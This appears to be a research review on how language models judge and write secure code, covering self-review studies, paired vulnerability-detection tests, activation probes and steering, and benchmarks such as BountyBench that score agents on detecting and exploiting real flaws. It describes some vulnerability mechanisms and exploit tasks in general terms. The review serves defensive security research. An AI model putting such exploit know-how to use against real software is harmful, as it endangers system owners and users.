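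Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, report that as models get stronger, they improve faster at judging answers than at generating them. On very hard questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's o3 answered 20% correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. However, when most answers are wrong, a judge can score well by rejecting all of them. In a related test, only about 65 of 500 answers were right, so this strategy would have scored 87%.

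The most precise judge, which combined o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 85.4%. It was still much more useful than rejecting everything. It accepted about 40 answers, of which 16 were right, so the share of right answers rose from 13% to 40%. But it also rejected three quarters of the right answers.

*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) reports that judges often exceed 70% accuracy on medical reasoning tasks where the models solve fewer than half the problems. A judge that rejected every answer would score above 50% on these tasks. The judges' accuracy ranged from 98–100% on questions about causes to 20–60% on questions that combine several conditions.

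Newer models do not always agree with themselves either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. (GPT-4's 75.8% from 2023 would be about 0.52 on this scale.) When GPT-5.2 wrote an example of a concept and later judged whether it was valid, it scored 0.86. When it rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answered its own question, it scored 0.13, which is not clearly better than chance. The score does not separate errors in rewriting the question from errors in answering it.

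They also compared each model's consistency with how many mistakes it repeated from a set of medical mistakes confirmed by doctors. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjusting for medical knowledge. This is weak evidence because it comes from only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on it. The link also depended heavily on one test, in which the model writes an incomplete justification and then judges it. Still, the result is another reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as evidence that the work is sound.

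The clearest recent cases of models judging better than they generate come from tasks where the model has to notice that something applies. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tested whether models know when to ignore a user's stored preferences. When asked directly, Gemma-4-31B-it correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should ignore. But those preferences showed up almost everywhere in its replies, with a leakage score of 9.44 out of 10.

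*PairPref* (2026), whose tests included newer models, also found a gap between choosing a suitable reply and writing one. In free writing, the measured difference in preference use between situations that called for it and those that didn't was 1.5 points for Claude Opus 5 and 10.9 points for GPT-6 Astra. Here the model has to identify, without prompting, an issue that a direct question would include, as it does when a programmer's request doesn't mention an overflow check.

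## Models reviewing the code they wrote

If a model judges code better than it writes it, it should be able to improve its own programs by checking them. This matters most for working programs, because ordinary tests find nothing wrong with them. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) collected programs that 12 models had written for 899 tasks with security tests. Among the working programs from open-weight models (models anyone can download), 24–60% failed a security test, depending on the model. The figure was 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

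### Copying a flaw, then recognising it

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) is the most informative recent test of self-review. It studies coding agents, which are models that can read and edit a project's files and run programs. It tests whether flaws in existing code lead an agent to write similar flaws, and whether the agent detects them.

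Their first experiment had 96 tasks, with 24 web applications in each of four programming frameworks. The agent had to write the server side of a new application. The project folder held up to five finished applications, which the new one did not depend on. The researchers prepared secure and insecure versions of these applications, and also ran the tasks without them. A program succeeded if it passed all its functional tests and withstood a set of attacks.

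The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in five real C/C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC. The researchers removed code that had once contained a memory flaw, described what it should do without mentioning the flaw, and asked the agent to write it. The two tasks in each pair differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. The researchers tested the agent's code with an input known to trigger the original flaw.

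In one OpenSC task, the missing code needed a bounds check. GPT-5.6 Sol read a similar file in both versions of the project and included the check only when that file had one.

In the C/C++ tasks, the share of secure programs was on average 35.4 points lower when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points across five agents and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91% to 42%. In the web tasks, the average gap was only 7.8 points. Compared with having no surrounding code, insecure code lowered the share by 3.4 points and secure code raised it by 4.4. Sun and colleagues suggest that the C/C++ gap is larger because an agent has to read the surrounding code to do the task.

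Only the surroundings differed within each pair, so they must have caused the gap. The gap may be a different size in ordinary projects, because the researchers chose places where similar code existed, and an automatic search found such code for only 253 of 804 candidate flaws.

They then took flawed C/C++ programs that three of the agents had written and continued each conversation in two branches. In one, they asked the agent to review its work, ending with "Does it contain any bugs?" In the other, they asked why it had written the code that way.

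| Model | Named the flaw when asked for bugs | Cited similar flawed code as its reason | Warned of the flaw unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% | |

The last column comes from a somewhat larger set of flawed programs, for which Claude Opus 5 gave a warning in 5.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. So the agents could usually find the flaw when asked, but almost never mentioned it otherwise.

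The differences between models are too small to interpret. The percentages imply 33 flawed programs each for GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra recognised only two more flaws. The explanations alone are weak evidence, since a model's account of its own choices can be wrong, but they agree with the results of the paired tasks, which show the influence of existing code without relying on the agent's reports.

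A review counted as correct only if it named the specific flaw. This is a stricter test than a yes-or-no question, but an agent can still improve its chances by listing many suspected bugs. Sun and colleagues did not ask for reviews of programs without flaws, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Two percentages that cannot be subtracted

Blain and Noiseux, whose array-reading request supplied the overflow example, report a similar contrast. They gave 500 prompts to seven models and found a suspected vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs. In a separate test, models reviewed 89 of their own programs that had a proven flaw and recognised 70 (78.7%) as flawed.

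The two figures come from different experiments, so the 23-point difference between them doesn't measure how much better the models were at judging than at writing. The self-review test used an earlier set of 50 prompts and five models, and 64.8% of the programs those models wrote were flagged, a higher rate than in the later experiment. The earlier experiment included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the later one included Claude Haiku 4.5.

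Subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong even if both came from the same prompts and models, because 55.8% is a share of all programs and 78.7% is a share of proven flaws. The models also reviewed only flawed code, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%.

| Model | Flagged programs, ordinary prompt | Flagged programs, security instructions | Proven flaws recognised |
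|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% | 12 of 18 |
| All five | 64.8% | 60.8% | 70 of 89 |

Mistral Large's perfect score could mean that it judges code very well or that it flags everything.

Some of the "proven" flaws may also be harmless in practice. For an overflow, Blain and Noiseux used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to find a number that makes the 32-bit multiplication wrap round. The same line may be safe on a 64-bit machine, so a model that calls it safe may be right. However, when they ran seven selected examples, six failed as predicted.

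Blain and Noiseux founded the company Cobalt AI, and they used their own analysis engine, COBALT, to determine which programs counted as flawed. They therefore have an interest in finding that models write flawed code and that competing tools miss it. Their data are public, so others can check the labels.

### False alarms on a model's own code

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng et al., 2025) tested 20 models on CoV-Eval, a benchmark that covers writing code, detecting vulnerabilities and repairing them. It concludes that most models identify vulnerable code well but still write it. The detection test doesn't support the claim that they identify it well, because it has 477 vulnerable programs and only 54 clean ones.

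Two models, Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B, caught every flaw and had an F1 of 94.64%. A judge that flags all 531 programs gets exactly the same result:

F1 = 2 × 477 / (2 × 477 + 54) = 94.64%

GPT-4o was hardly different. Its scores imply that it flagged 475 of the 477 vulnerable programs and 52 of the 54 clean ones.

Mou and colleagues also had each model review the 324 programs it had written, many of them sound. They single out InternLM2 and Llama 3 8B for recognising 92% of their own vulnerabilities. However, the published numbers are consistent only if this 92% is the share of *sound* programs that the models cleared. InternLM2 wrote 235 sound programs and 89 flawed ones. Its "recall" of 92.34% is 217 out of 235, and no whole number out of 89 gives that percentage. Its accuracy of 74.69% means 242 correct verdicts, which leaves 25 for the flawed programs, so it caught only 28% of them.

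The same calculation works for the other models:

| Model | Recall on its own flaws | False-alarm rate | Difference | Accuracy | Accuracy if it always answered "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 81.5% | 26.7% | +54.7 points | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 36.9% | +40.4 points | 67.0% | 72.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.7% | 22.9% | +37.8 points | 72.8% | 74.1% |
| InternLM2 7B | 28.1% | 7.7% | +20.4 points | 74.7% | 72.5% |
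| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 7.9% | +13.2 points | 73.5% | 73.8% |
| CodeShell 7B | 99.0% | 99.5% | −0.5 points | 32.4% | 67.6% |

Accuracy does not show most of the important differences between these models. GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3 8B are within two points of each other in accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo caught nearly four times the share of flaws. CodeShell has almost perfect recall but cannot distinguish its flawed programs from its sound ones.

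These are old models, and the labels are noisy because a specially trained model decided which programs were flawed, and it agreed with human experts only 74–78% of the time. Still, the larger models clearly had some ability to judge their own code, but their false-alarm rate was high.

An earlier study has the opposite problem and makes its judges look worse than they were. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents*, Gong, Duan and colleagues (2024) had four models write code for 121 Python tasks, and about three quarters of the programs were vulnerable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then reviewed all the programs, and each prompt named the CWE class to look for. GPT-3.5 was right about its own code 47.9% of the time, and GPT-4 was right about its own 74.4% of the time. Always answering "vulnerable" would have been right 76.0% of the time on GPT-3.5's code and 75.2%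 on GPT-4's.

Most of the errors were missed flaws, although Gong and colleagues blame false alarms. Across all four models' code, GPT-3.5 caught at most 32% of the flaws and GPT-4 at most 71%. Gong and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 4.3% for GPT-3.5 and 3.1% for GPT-4, but they divided by all 484 programs instead of only the sound ones. Dividing by the 115 programs that passed every check gives at most 18% and 13%. GPT-4 was therefore a fairly good judge when it knew what to look for, even though always giving the same answer would have been at least as accurate.

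Both models were worst at repairing their own code. GPT-4 fixed 50 of its own 91 flawed programs, but 56 to 58 of the 91 to 95 written by each of the other models. The difference is only a few programs, but it is consistent with the finding outside security that reasoning models are better at judging answers from other model families than their own.

False alarms matter more as models write fewer flaws. Suppose a model writes 1,000 working programs, of which 60 are insecure, and its review flags 70% of the insecure programs and 10% of the secure ones. It will flag 42 insecure programs and 94 secure ones. If the model then rewrites every program it flagged, it will change more secure programs than insecure ones, and may break some of them.

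### Why a second look often fails

Reasoning models have time to review their code before anyone sees it. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SecReason*, studied the reasoning of six open-weight models on 173 tasks. Between 52% and 99.8% of the lines in the final programs already appeared, word for word, in a draft within the reasoning. The models finished that draft 45–89% of the way through, and then wrote between 203 and 6,028 more tokens (words or parts of words) on average before delivering the program. (All these ranges are across models and benchmarks.)

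The models often failed to use this time well. In one example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Early in its reasoning, it listed two characters that the prefix must not contain, but its draft did not check for them. The model then reread the draft, decided that the checks were sufficient and delivered the program unchanged. It may have missed the omission because nothing in the draft referred to those characters.

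Models sometimes fix vulnerabilities in their own drafts. Han and colleagues ran an automatic checker over the models' reasoning and found 45 cases in which a model drafted a vulnerable program and repaired it unaided. In another 299 cases, the checker flagged a draft and the final program was insecure. By this count, the models repaired about one flawed draft in eight.

The researchers then told two of the models that their code had to meet strict security requirements, and told them to reread the draft and fix any weaknesses. A manual audit of the 187 programs that were still insecure found that in 72% of them, the model had identified the potential flaw but either declined to fix it, for instance because nobody had asked for the protection, or fixed it incompletely. In the other 28%, the model considered unrelated risks and missed the flaw. Failing to recognize the flaw was therefore not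 the main problem in these cases, although the sample leaves out every program that the instruction had already made secure.

A warning that named the flaw and suggested a fix worked much better. It raised the share of secure, working programs to 73–98% on tasks where unaided models had managed less than 15%. Timing mattered less, since giving the same warnings after delivery lowered results by at most six points. But the checker's rules came from the same tasks. Rules built from half the tasks caught only 7% of the insecure programs in the other half. The experiment shows what models can do with a good warning, but not how to produce one for a new project.

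A model that reviews its own code can also break it. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models criticise and improve their own code, then ran functional and security tests on the result. On CWEval, a benchmark of short functions, the share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working programs that were secure rose from 71.3% to 95.8%. But the share of all its programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%, so the share that were both working and secure fell slightly, from 60.5% to 57.1%. In one task, the model replaced the encryption method with a better one whose output the rest of the system could not read.

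Self-critique may make code more secure when it is specific. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), 64% of programs were secure when the model's self-critique named particular lines, functions or fixes, compared with 56% when it gave general advice. This is only a correlation, and models may produce more specific criticism for problems they can already solve.

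### Habit, missing prompts and missing knowledge

A model may write a flaw that it can recognise, or at least should, because it is imitating common code, because the request did not prompt it to take security into account, or because it does not understand the flaw well enough.

Blain and Noiseux tested the second explanation by adding security instructions, which cut the share of flagged programs from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten programs out of 250. The instructions included guarding against integer overflow, yet flaws in memory allocation hardly changed. Blain and Noiseux attribute this to training on public C code, which rarely checks the multiplications used to calculate allocation sizes. The models recognised most of the proven flaws on review, so habit explains this result better than ignorance does. Some models may also have added a check in a form that COBALT did not detect.

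Newer studies, which test programs by running them, find larger effects. Patir and colleagues report that a security reminder raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's share of secure, working programs on CWEval from 60.5% to 72.3%, but only from 34.2% to 38.3% on whole web applications. Han and colleagues told models to reread and fix their drafts, which raised the share much more, from 4.5–14.4% to 55.5–66.2%. They chose tasks the models had already failed at least once, which exaggerates the improvement a little. But the models had failed most of their attempts at these tasks, so chance can't explain much of the improvement.

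The difference is most likely because a reasoning model can act on such an instruction before it delivers the program, while most of Blain and Noiseux's models answered directly. Very small models seem to benefit less from the instruction. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) gave a security instruction to four code models with at most 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The share of reasoning steps about security rose from 7% to 18%, and the share of functions with a recognisable check rose from 23% to 39%. But at least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check did not contain one. The researchers detected checks by searching for typical code patterns, so they will have missed some.

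Existing code influences even strong agents after they are reminded about security. In Sun and colleagues' C/C++ tasks, a general security hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 100% when the surrounding code was secure, but only to 68% when it was insecure. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap for all five. In the web tasks, insecure surrounding code did less harm when agents were warned against copying bugs than when they were told to follow the project's style, but secure code also helped less. The warned agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, not just on the insecure parts.

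Rahman and colleagues' results also fit the habit explanation. When a model wrote several programs for the same task, 86% of the insecure working programs were in sets where all the others were insecure too. Occasional carelessness would produce a flaw in only some versions. The task also explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the choice of model explained 6%. But missing knowledge could produce the same pattern, because a model that doesn't understand a flaw will also repeat it every time. A security test that requires something the prompt never mentions could produce it too.

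This repetition limits what a model can gain by choosing among its own programs, because no selector can help when every candidate has the same flaw. Rahman and colleagues built a selector that compares how readily a model would copy each part of a program during a security review and during a style review. It uses word probabilities and does not need the internal signals of the model that wrote the code. Where the choice mattered, it picked a secure program 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random pick. That is a much clearer gain than most models achieved on general questions.

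Patir and colleagues measured knowledge directly, with 6,382 questions about secure coding principles. The four models they compared averaged 86–97% on the different question sets. On CWEval, the share of the models' programs that were both secure and working was 47.9 percentage points lower than their knowledge score. On BaxBench, a benchmark of whole web applications, it was 72.9 points lower.

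These gaps overstate how much security knowledge goes unused. The two scores are not on the same scale, and a program that doesn't run counts as a failure even if its security measures are fine. Qwen2.5-14B produced a working application in only 12.8% of the BaxBench tasks. The questions also asked about principles, so a high score does not show that a model can find a flaw in a piece of code.

The principle alone was sometimes not enough. The models were weakest on questions about why breaking a rule for C or C++ creates a vulnerability. In one programming task, a model had to put text from a user into the header of a web response, where a line break would let the user add their own content. The model validated the text, as the principle requires, but it checked that the characters were correctly encoded, and line breaks pass that check. A reminder about security would not have helped this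 model, and it might well have approved the code when reviewing it, because the validation step looks like the right one.

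## Telling vulnerable code from its repaired version

Some of the self-review tests used only flawed code, so a model could pass them by flagging everything. A paired test is harder because the judge must also recognize the repaired version as safe. In the allocation example, the judge must notice the added comparison and work out whether it stops every harmful n. A check that rejected only values above two billion would look much like the repair but would still allow the harmful value 2^30 + 1.

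### Judging one function at a time

The best-known paired test comes from PrimeVul, a dataset that Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. They removed duplicates, which had put test examples in the training data of earlier models. They then matched 5,480 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, keeping only pairs that shared at least 80% of their text.

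StarCoder2, an open model, was trained further on PrimeVul and tested on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its repaired version. It judged both functions correctly in 2.3% of the pairs, called both safe in 88.3%, called both vulnerable in 8.2% and got both wrong in 1.2%. On the full test set, where most functions are harmless, its accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 97.3% for calling every function safe.

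Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven models through online services and 61 open models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Each model read one function at a time, without tools, and the majority of three verdicts counted as its answer. Across six sets of pairs, the seven online models judged 6–25% of pairs correctly. On PrimeVul, they scored 7–18%, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4 in 2024, so scores on this test have barely improved in two years.

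The share of correct pairs can mislead, because a coin flip gets 25% of pairs right, more than 65 of the 68 models did. But a coin also reverses 25% of pairs, flagging the repaired function and clearing the vulnerable one. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract:

net score = share of pairs judged correctly − share of pairs reversed

A judge that flags at random has a net score of about zero, however often it flags. These are some of the results on the largest set, with 1,000 pairs:

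| Judge | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | +21.7 | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | +15.8 | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | +9.2 | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | +9.5 | 59.0% |
| Coin flip | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50.0% |
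| Flagging everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 66.7% |

The small Qwen3-8B judged more pairs correctly than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reversed the labels on about six times as many. GPT-5.2 has the best F1 in the table, half a point above the score from flagging everything as vulnerable. All four models reacted to the repair, but not very often. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was indistinguishable from zero.

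Some of these pairs may be impossible to judge, because whether a function is dangerous can depend on how other code calls it. Nobody measured how well people do on these pairs. Still, Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a multi-agent system that got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right after first writing out how the code was supposed to behave.

False alarms are also common outside strictly paired tests. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports false-alarm rates of 10–50% for six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on single functions in C, Java and Python.

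### Why the verdicts go wrong

Misreading the code seems to be a minor cause of the errors. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Liu and Gao had the model deepseek-chat judge 30 PrimeVul pairs, and it got 10 right. They then added correct notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The notes listed which checks protect each risky operation and what the function fails to guarantee. With these notes, the model got 11 pairs right. When the notes came as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6, because it tended to declare a function safe once it had worked through the list. Its statements about individual lines were almost always correct, but it overlooked things or drew the wrong conclusion.

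The main study used 916 PrimeVul pairs and planted false notes. False assurances that a missing check was present lowered some models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. A likely reason is that a model can refute a false alarm by finding the check, but to refute a false assurance it has to search the whole function and establish that the check is absent.

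When models were given false assurances, having them verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. A second model recovered half as much, and its gain was not statistically significant.

### Judging a change with the whole project at hand

Agents that can read the rest of a project do much better at finding flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into a project such as Firefox or OpenSSL. The agent received the change, the programmer's message and the project, but no hint about the flaw, and it got credit only for explaining the cause. In one case, a program had begun to expect a different kind of index, but one caller still passed the old kind and so reached the wrong table. An agent would get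 credit for explaining this mismatch, but not for a general warning about bounds on the same line.

The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three in four, and 23 flaws were missed by all eight models. In 68% of the misses, the agent had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but identified the wrong mechanism. A yes-or-no test would have counted those reports as successes, so the results on single functions may even overstate the models' ability.

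These figures measure recall, and the results on the repaired versions can't be used to calculate a paired score. Claude Opus 5.5, which graded the reports, never found the removed flaw still present in a repaired change. But it was instructed to check whether the flaw was still in the code, so it would also have rejected a report from an agent that overlooked the repair and wrongly reported the flaw. The false-alarm rate is therefore still unknown, although Yang and colleagues note that agents often wrote nearly identical reports for both versions.

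Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, conclude that by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and repair vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Within months, open-weight models matched them at finding and confirming vulnerabilities. The review rates a system by the share of its reports that are correct, since nobody knows how many flaws the system missed.

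By late 2026, models could find many real flaws when given a whole project, but there was no comparable evidence that they could recognise sound code. This fits the theory, in which it is easier to prove that code has a flaw than that it has none.

### Reading the model's activations

A model's written verdict may leave out information that the model holds internally. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tested this on five open-weight models with 7 to 33 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

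1. The model reads a function. At each of its layers, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations.
2. Wiryadi picks one layer and combines its lists into a single list h, usually by keeping the largest value in each position.
3. He fits a weight for each position, w, and a constant, b, so that the formula below gives values near 1 for vulnerable functions and near 0 for repaired ones. The model itself does not change.
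4. He then freezes the probe and applies it to new functions.

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The training examples were pairs of Python functions from four CWE classes: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The main test used 147 real Python vulnerabilities from other classes, each of which programmers had fixed by changing a single function. The probe was correct on a pair if it gave the vulnerable function a higher risk score than the repaired one.

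Chance is 50% here because a score unrelated to security is equally likely to be higher on either function. This task is easier than the paired tests above. A probe that gives the vulnerable function 0.83 and the repaired one 0.79 ranks the pair correctly, although a judge with a threshold of 0.5 would flag both.

| Model | Pairs the probe ranked correctly | 95% interval | Best of three prompts |
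|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 52.8–68.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 57.8–73.7% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 52.7–68.5% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 58.6–74.3% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 55.2–70.9% | 56.2% |

For the last column, Wiryadi asked the same model whether each function was vulnerable and compared the probability it gave to "yes". One prompt included no examples, another included a few, and the third let the model reason before answering. The probe did better than the best prompt for every model, but the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder, which also failed to answer more often than the others. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the difference was about five of the 147 vulnerabilities.

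The written verdicts did far worse. The models wrote the same word for both functions in 72–97% of pairs and judged both correctly in only 1–13%, depending on the model and prompt. Much of the contrast comes from the format, since a written "yes" doesn't show whether the model was 60% or 95% sure. When Cichoń and Dmitruk count identical verdicts as half a win, a net score of +21.7 becomes 50 + 21.7/2, or about 61%. On that scale, Grok 4.3's written verdicts match the lower end of Wiryadi's probe results, though on different pairs.

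### What a probe may be reading

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may be a surface feature that only correlates with flaws. For instance, repairs usually add code, so a probe could do well by labelling longer functions as repaired.

Cichoń and Dmitruk checked this with their own probes on C and C++ pairs. For the six models where they compared methods, the probes ranked 81–82% of pairs correctly, against 50–57% for the models' written verdicts. But the repaired function was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so always calling the shorter function vulnerable would have beaten every probe.

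Length did not fully explain the probes' accuracy. On 564 pairs of nearly equal length, the typical probe still ranked 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier that only counted words and symbols. On the 125 pairs where the repair had removed code, the typical probe fell to 55%, close to chance. The probes had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code that repairs add, such as extra checks. Recognising such code is useful, but it is far from enough to tell whether a function is safe.

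Wiryadi compared his probes with prompts but not with a length-based rule, so surface features may explain part of his result too. The transfer to new CWE classes is evidence against reliance on very specific features, such as the spelling of database commands, but it doesn't rule out reliance on the general appearance of repaired Python. In preliminary tests on flaw classes found mostly in C and C++, the probe's ranking was at chance.

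### Steering a model while it writes

A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. One way to test whether the model uses that information is to change the activations and see if the model's code changes. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) tried this with three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*.

They fitted a probe for each of nine CWE classes and computed a correction Δ for each. The simplest correction is a difference of averages:

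Δ = average activations on secure code − average activations on vulnerable code

The probes checked the model's activations before it wrote each token. If a probe signalled a risk, the researchers added the matching correction, which weakened as the program grew longer. Without this weakening, one version of the method made slightly more programs secure, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a general programming test fell from 82.0% to 69.6%.

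The best correction raised that model's share of secure programs from 76.8% to 85.7% and also slightly improved its general programming. The 14-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 87.8% to 88.5%. A static analyser classified the programs as secure or insecure, and such tools miss many vulnerabilities. Rahman and colleagues, using four other analysers, got a relevant warning for only 15% of working but insecure programs.

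So the activations at least influence what the model writes, though the direction may not represent security itself. When Yu and colleagues pushed the 7-billion-parameter model the opposite way, two of their four methods made its code slightly more secure by the analyser's count. They suggest that the corrections for all the CWE classes may have partly cancelled each other out when combined in this reverse push.

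### Predicting a flaw before the model writes it

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, looked even earlier, at the activations on the last token of the prompt. They made small random changes to programming requests and tested the code that three open models wrote. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made DeepSeek-Coder leave out a check on where an archive's files would be unpacked. The model had included that check for the original request, so it could write it.

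They then trained probes to predict whether the code would both work and be secure. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is again chance. The average AUC was 0.753 for flaws in handling input, such as a missing check, and 0.674 for insecure defaults, such as a weak encryption setting. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model has to plan a check before it starts writing, because a check changes the structure of the whole function, but that it can choose a setting when it reaches that word.

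This explanation is plausible but needs a separate test. The researchers sorted the flaws into two groups by hand in light of the probe results, which makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. They also trained each probe on variants of a single request, so a probe may have learned which wordings disrupt that task. And because code counted as a success only if it was both working and secure, a probe could score well partly by predicting broken code.

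### Confidence is a poor guide

A simpler internal signal is the probability the model gives to each token it writes. Rahman and colleagues measured a program's uncertainty as

U = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token)

where n is the number of tokens. U is near zero if the model was almost sure of every token. If insecure code came from hesitation, U should be higher for insecure programs.

Models' uncertainty barely distinguished insecure programs from secure ones. It ranked insecure programs higher with an AUC of 0.61 overall and 0.47 on CWEval, where models were slightly more confident in insecure code. Uncertainty was even worse at locating flaws. The most uncertain statement was the vulnerable one in 5% of programs, while a random choice would have been right in 9%. For example, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program that dangerously ran a user's arithmetic expression as code, but the model was most uncertain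 about a list of forbidden words a few lines earlier.

This makes sense if the flaw is a habit, since a model has no reason to hesitate over a check it always leaves out.

Asking for a verdict on the finished program worked better. Choosing among programs written for the same task by the probability that a 32-billion-parameter model gave to "yes, this is vulnerable" worked as well as using Rahman and colleagues' own selector. Those programs can differ in many places, unlike a function and its repair. Flagging individual programs across different tasks was much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 21% of the insecure programs, with a false-alarm rate of 12%.

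### Information, verdicts and writing

A model can therefore hold information about a flaw without giving a correct verdict, and neither one determines how securely it writes. Yu and colleagues measured all three in the same models:

| Model | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of written verdicts | Programs without a detected flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 69% | 51% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 79% | 49% | 76.8% |
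| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 82% | 40% | 87.8% |

The columns use different scales, and the 14-billion-parameter model's verdicts look worse than they were because about a quarter of its answers were unusable. Still, the probes became more accurate with model size while the verdicts did not, and the smallest model wrote secure code more often than the middle one.

If a model wrongly judges whether code is vulnerable, that is weak evidence that it lacks the relevant information. Finding the information with a probe is also weak evidence that the model can use it. This matters to a developer who wants to remove one ability and keep another, because a model that stops giving correct answers may still hold the information behind them.

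## Benchmarks that score finding and exploiting separately

In the tests on single functions, researchers had already chosen the code for the model to judge. Attackers and defenders usually start with a whole program and have to work out which parts to read, so finding a flaw takes searching as well as judging. An agent can fail because it never opened the right file. Whether finding or exploiting is harder varies across benchmarks that score them separately, largely because the benchmarks differ in how much searching they require and how complete the exploit has to be.

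### The same flaws with more or less information

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, built tests from 40 vulnerabilities in 25 open-source projects. Outside researchers had originally reported these flaws for rewards of between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw provides three tasks:

| Task | What the agent receives | What it must produce | How the researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
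| Detect | The code and a running copy of the software | An exploit for any flaw | It works now but fails once a known flaw is repaired, or it damages the server or its data |
| Exploit | The same, plus a description of one flaw and the effect to achieve | An exploit for that flaw | It works now but fails on the repaired version |
| Patch | The same code and a description of the flaw | Repaired code | The software still works and a known exploit fails |

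One of the flaws was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Users could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked whether they were allowed to. In Detect, the agent had to find the missing check and demonstrate the deletion, while in Exploit it was told about the flaw and only had to carry out the deletion.

Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task:

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
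|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex CLI, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
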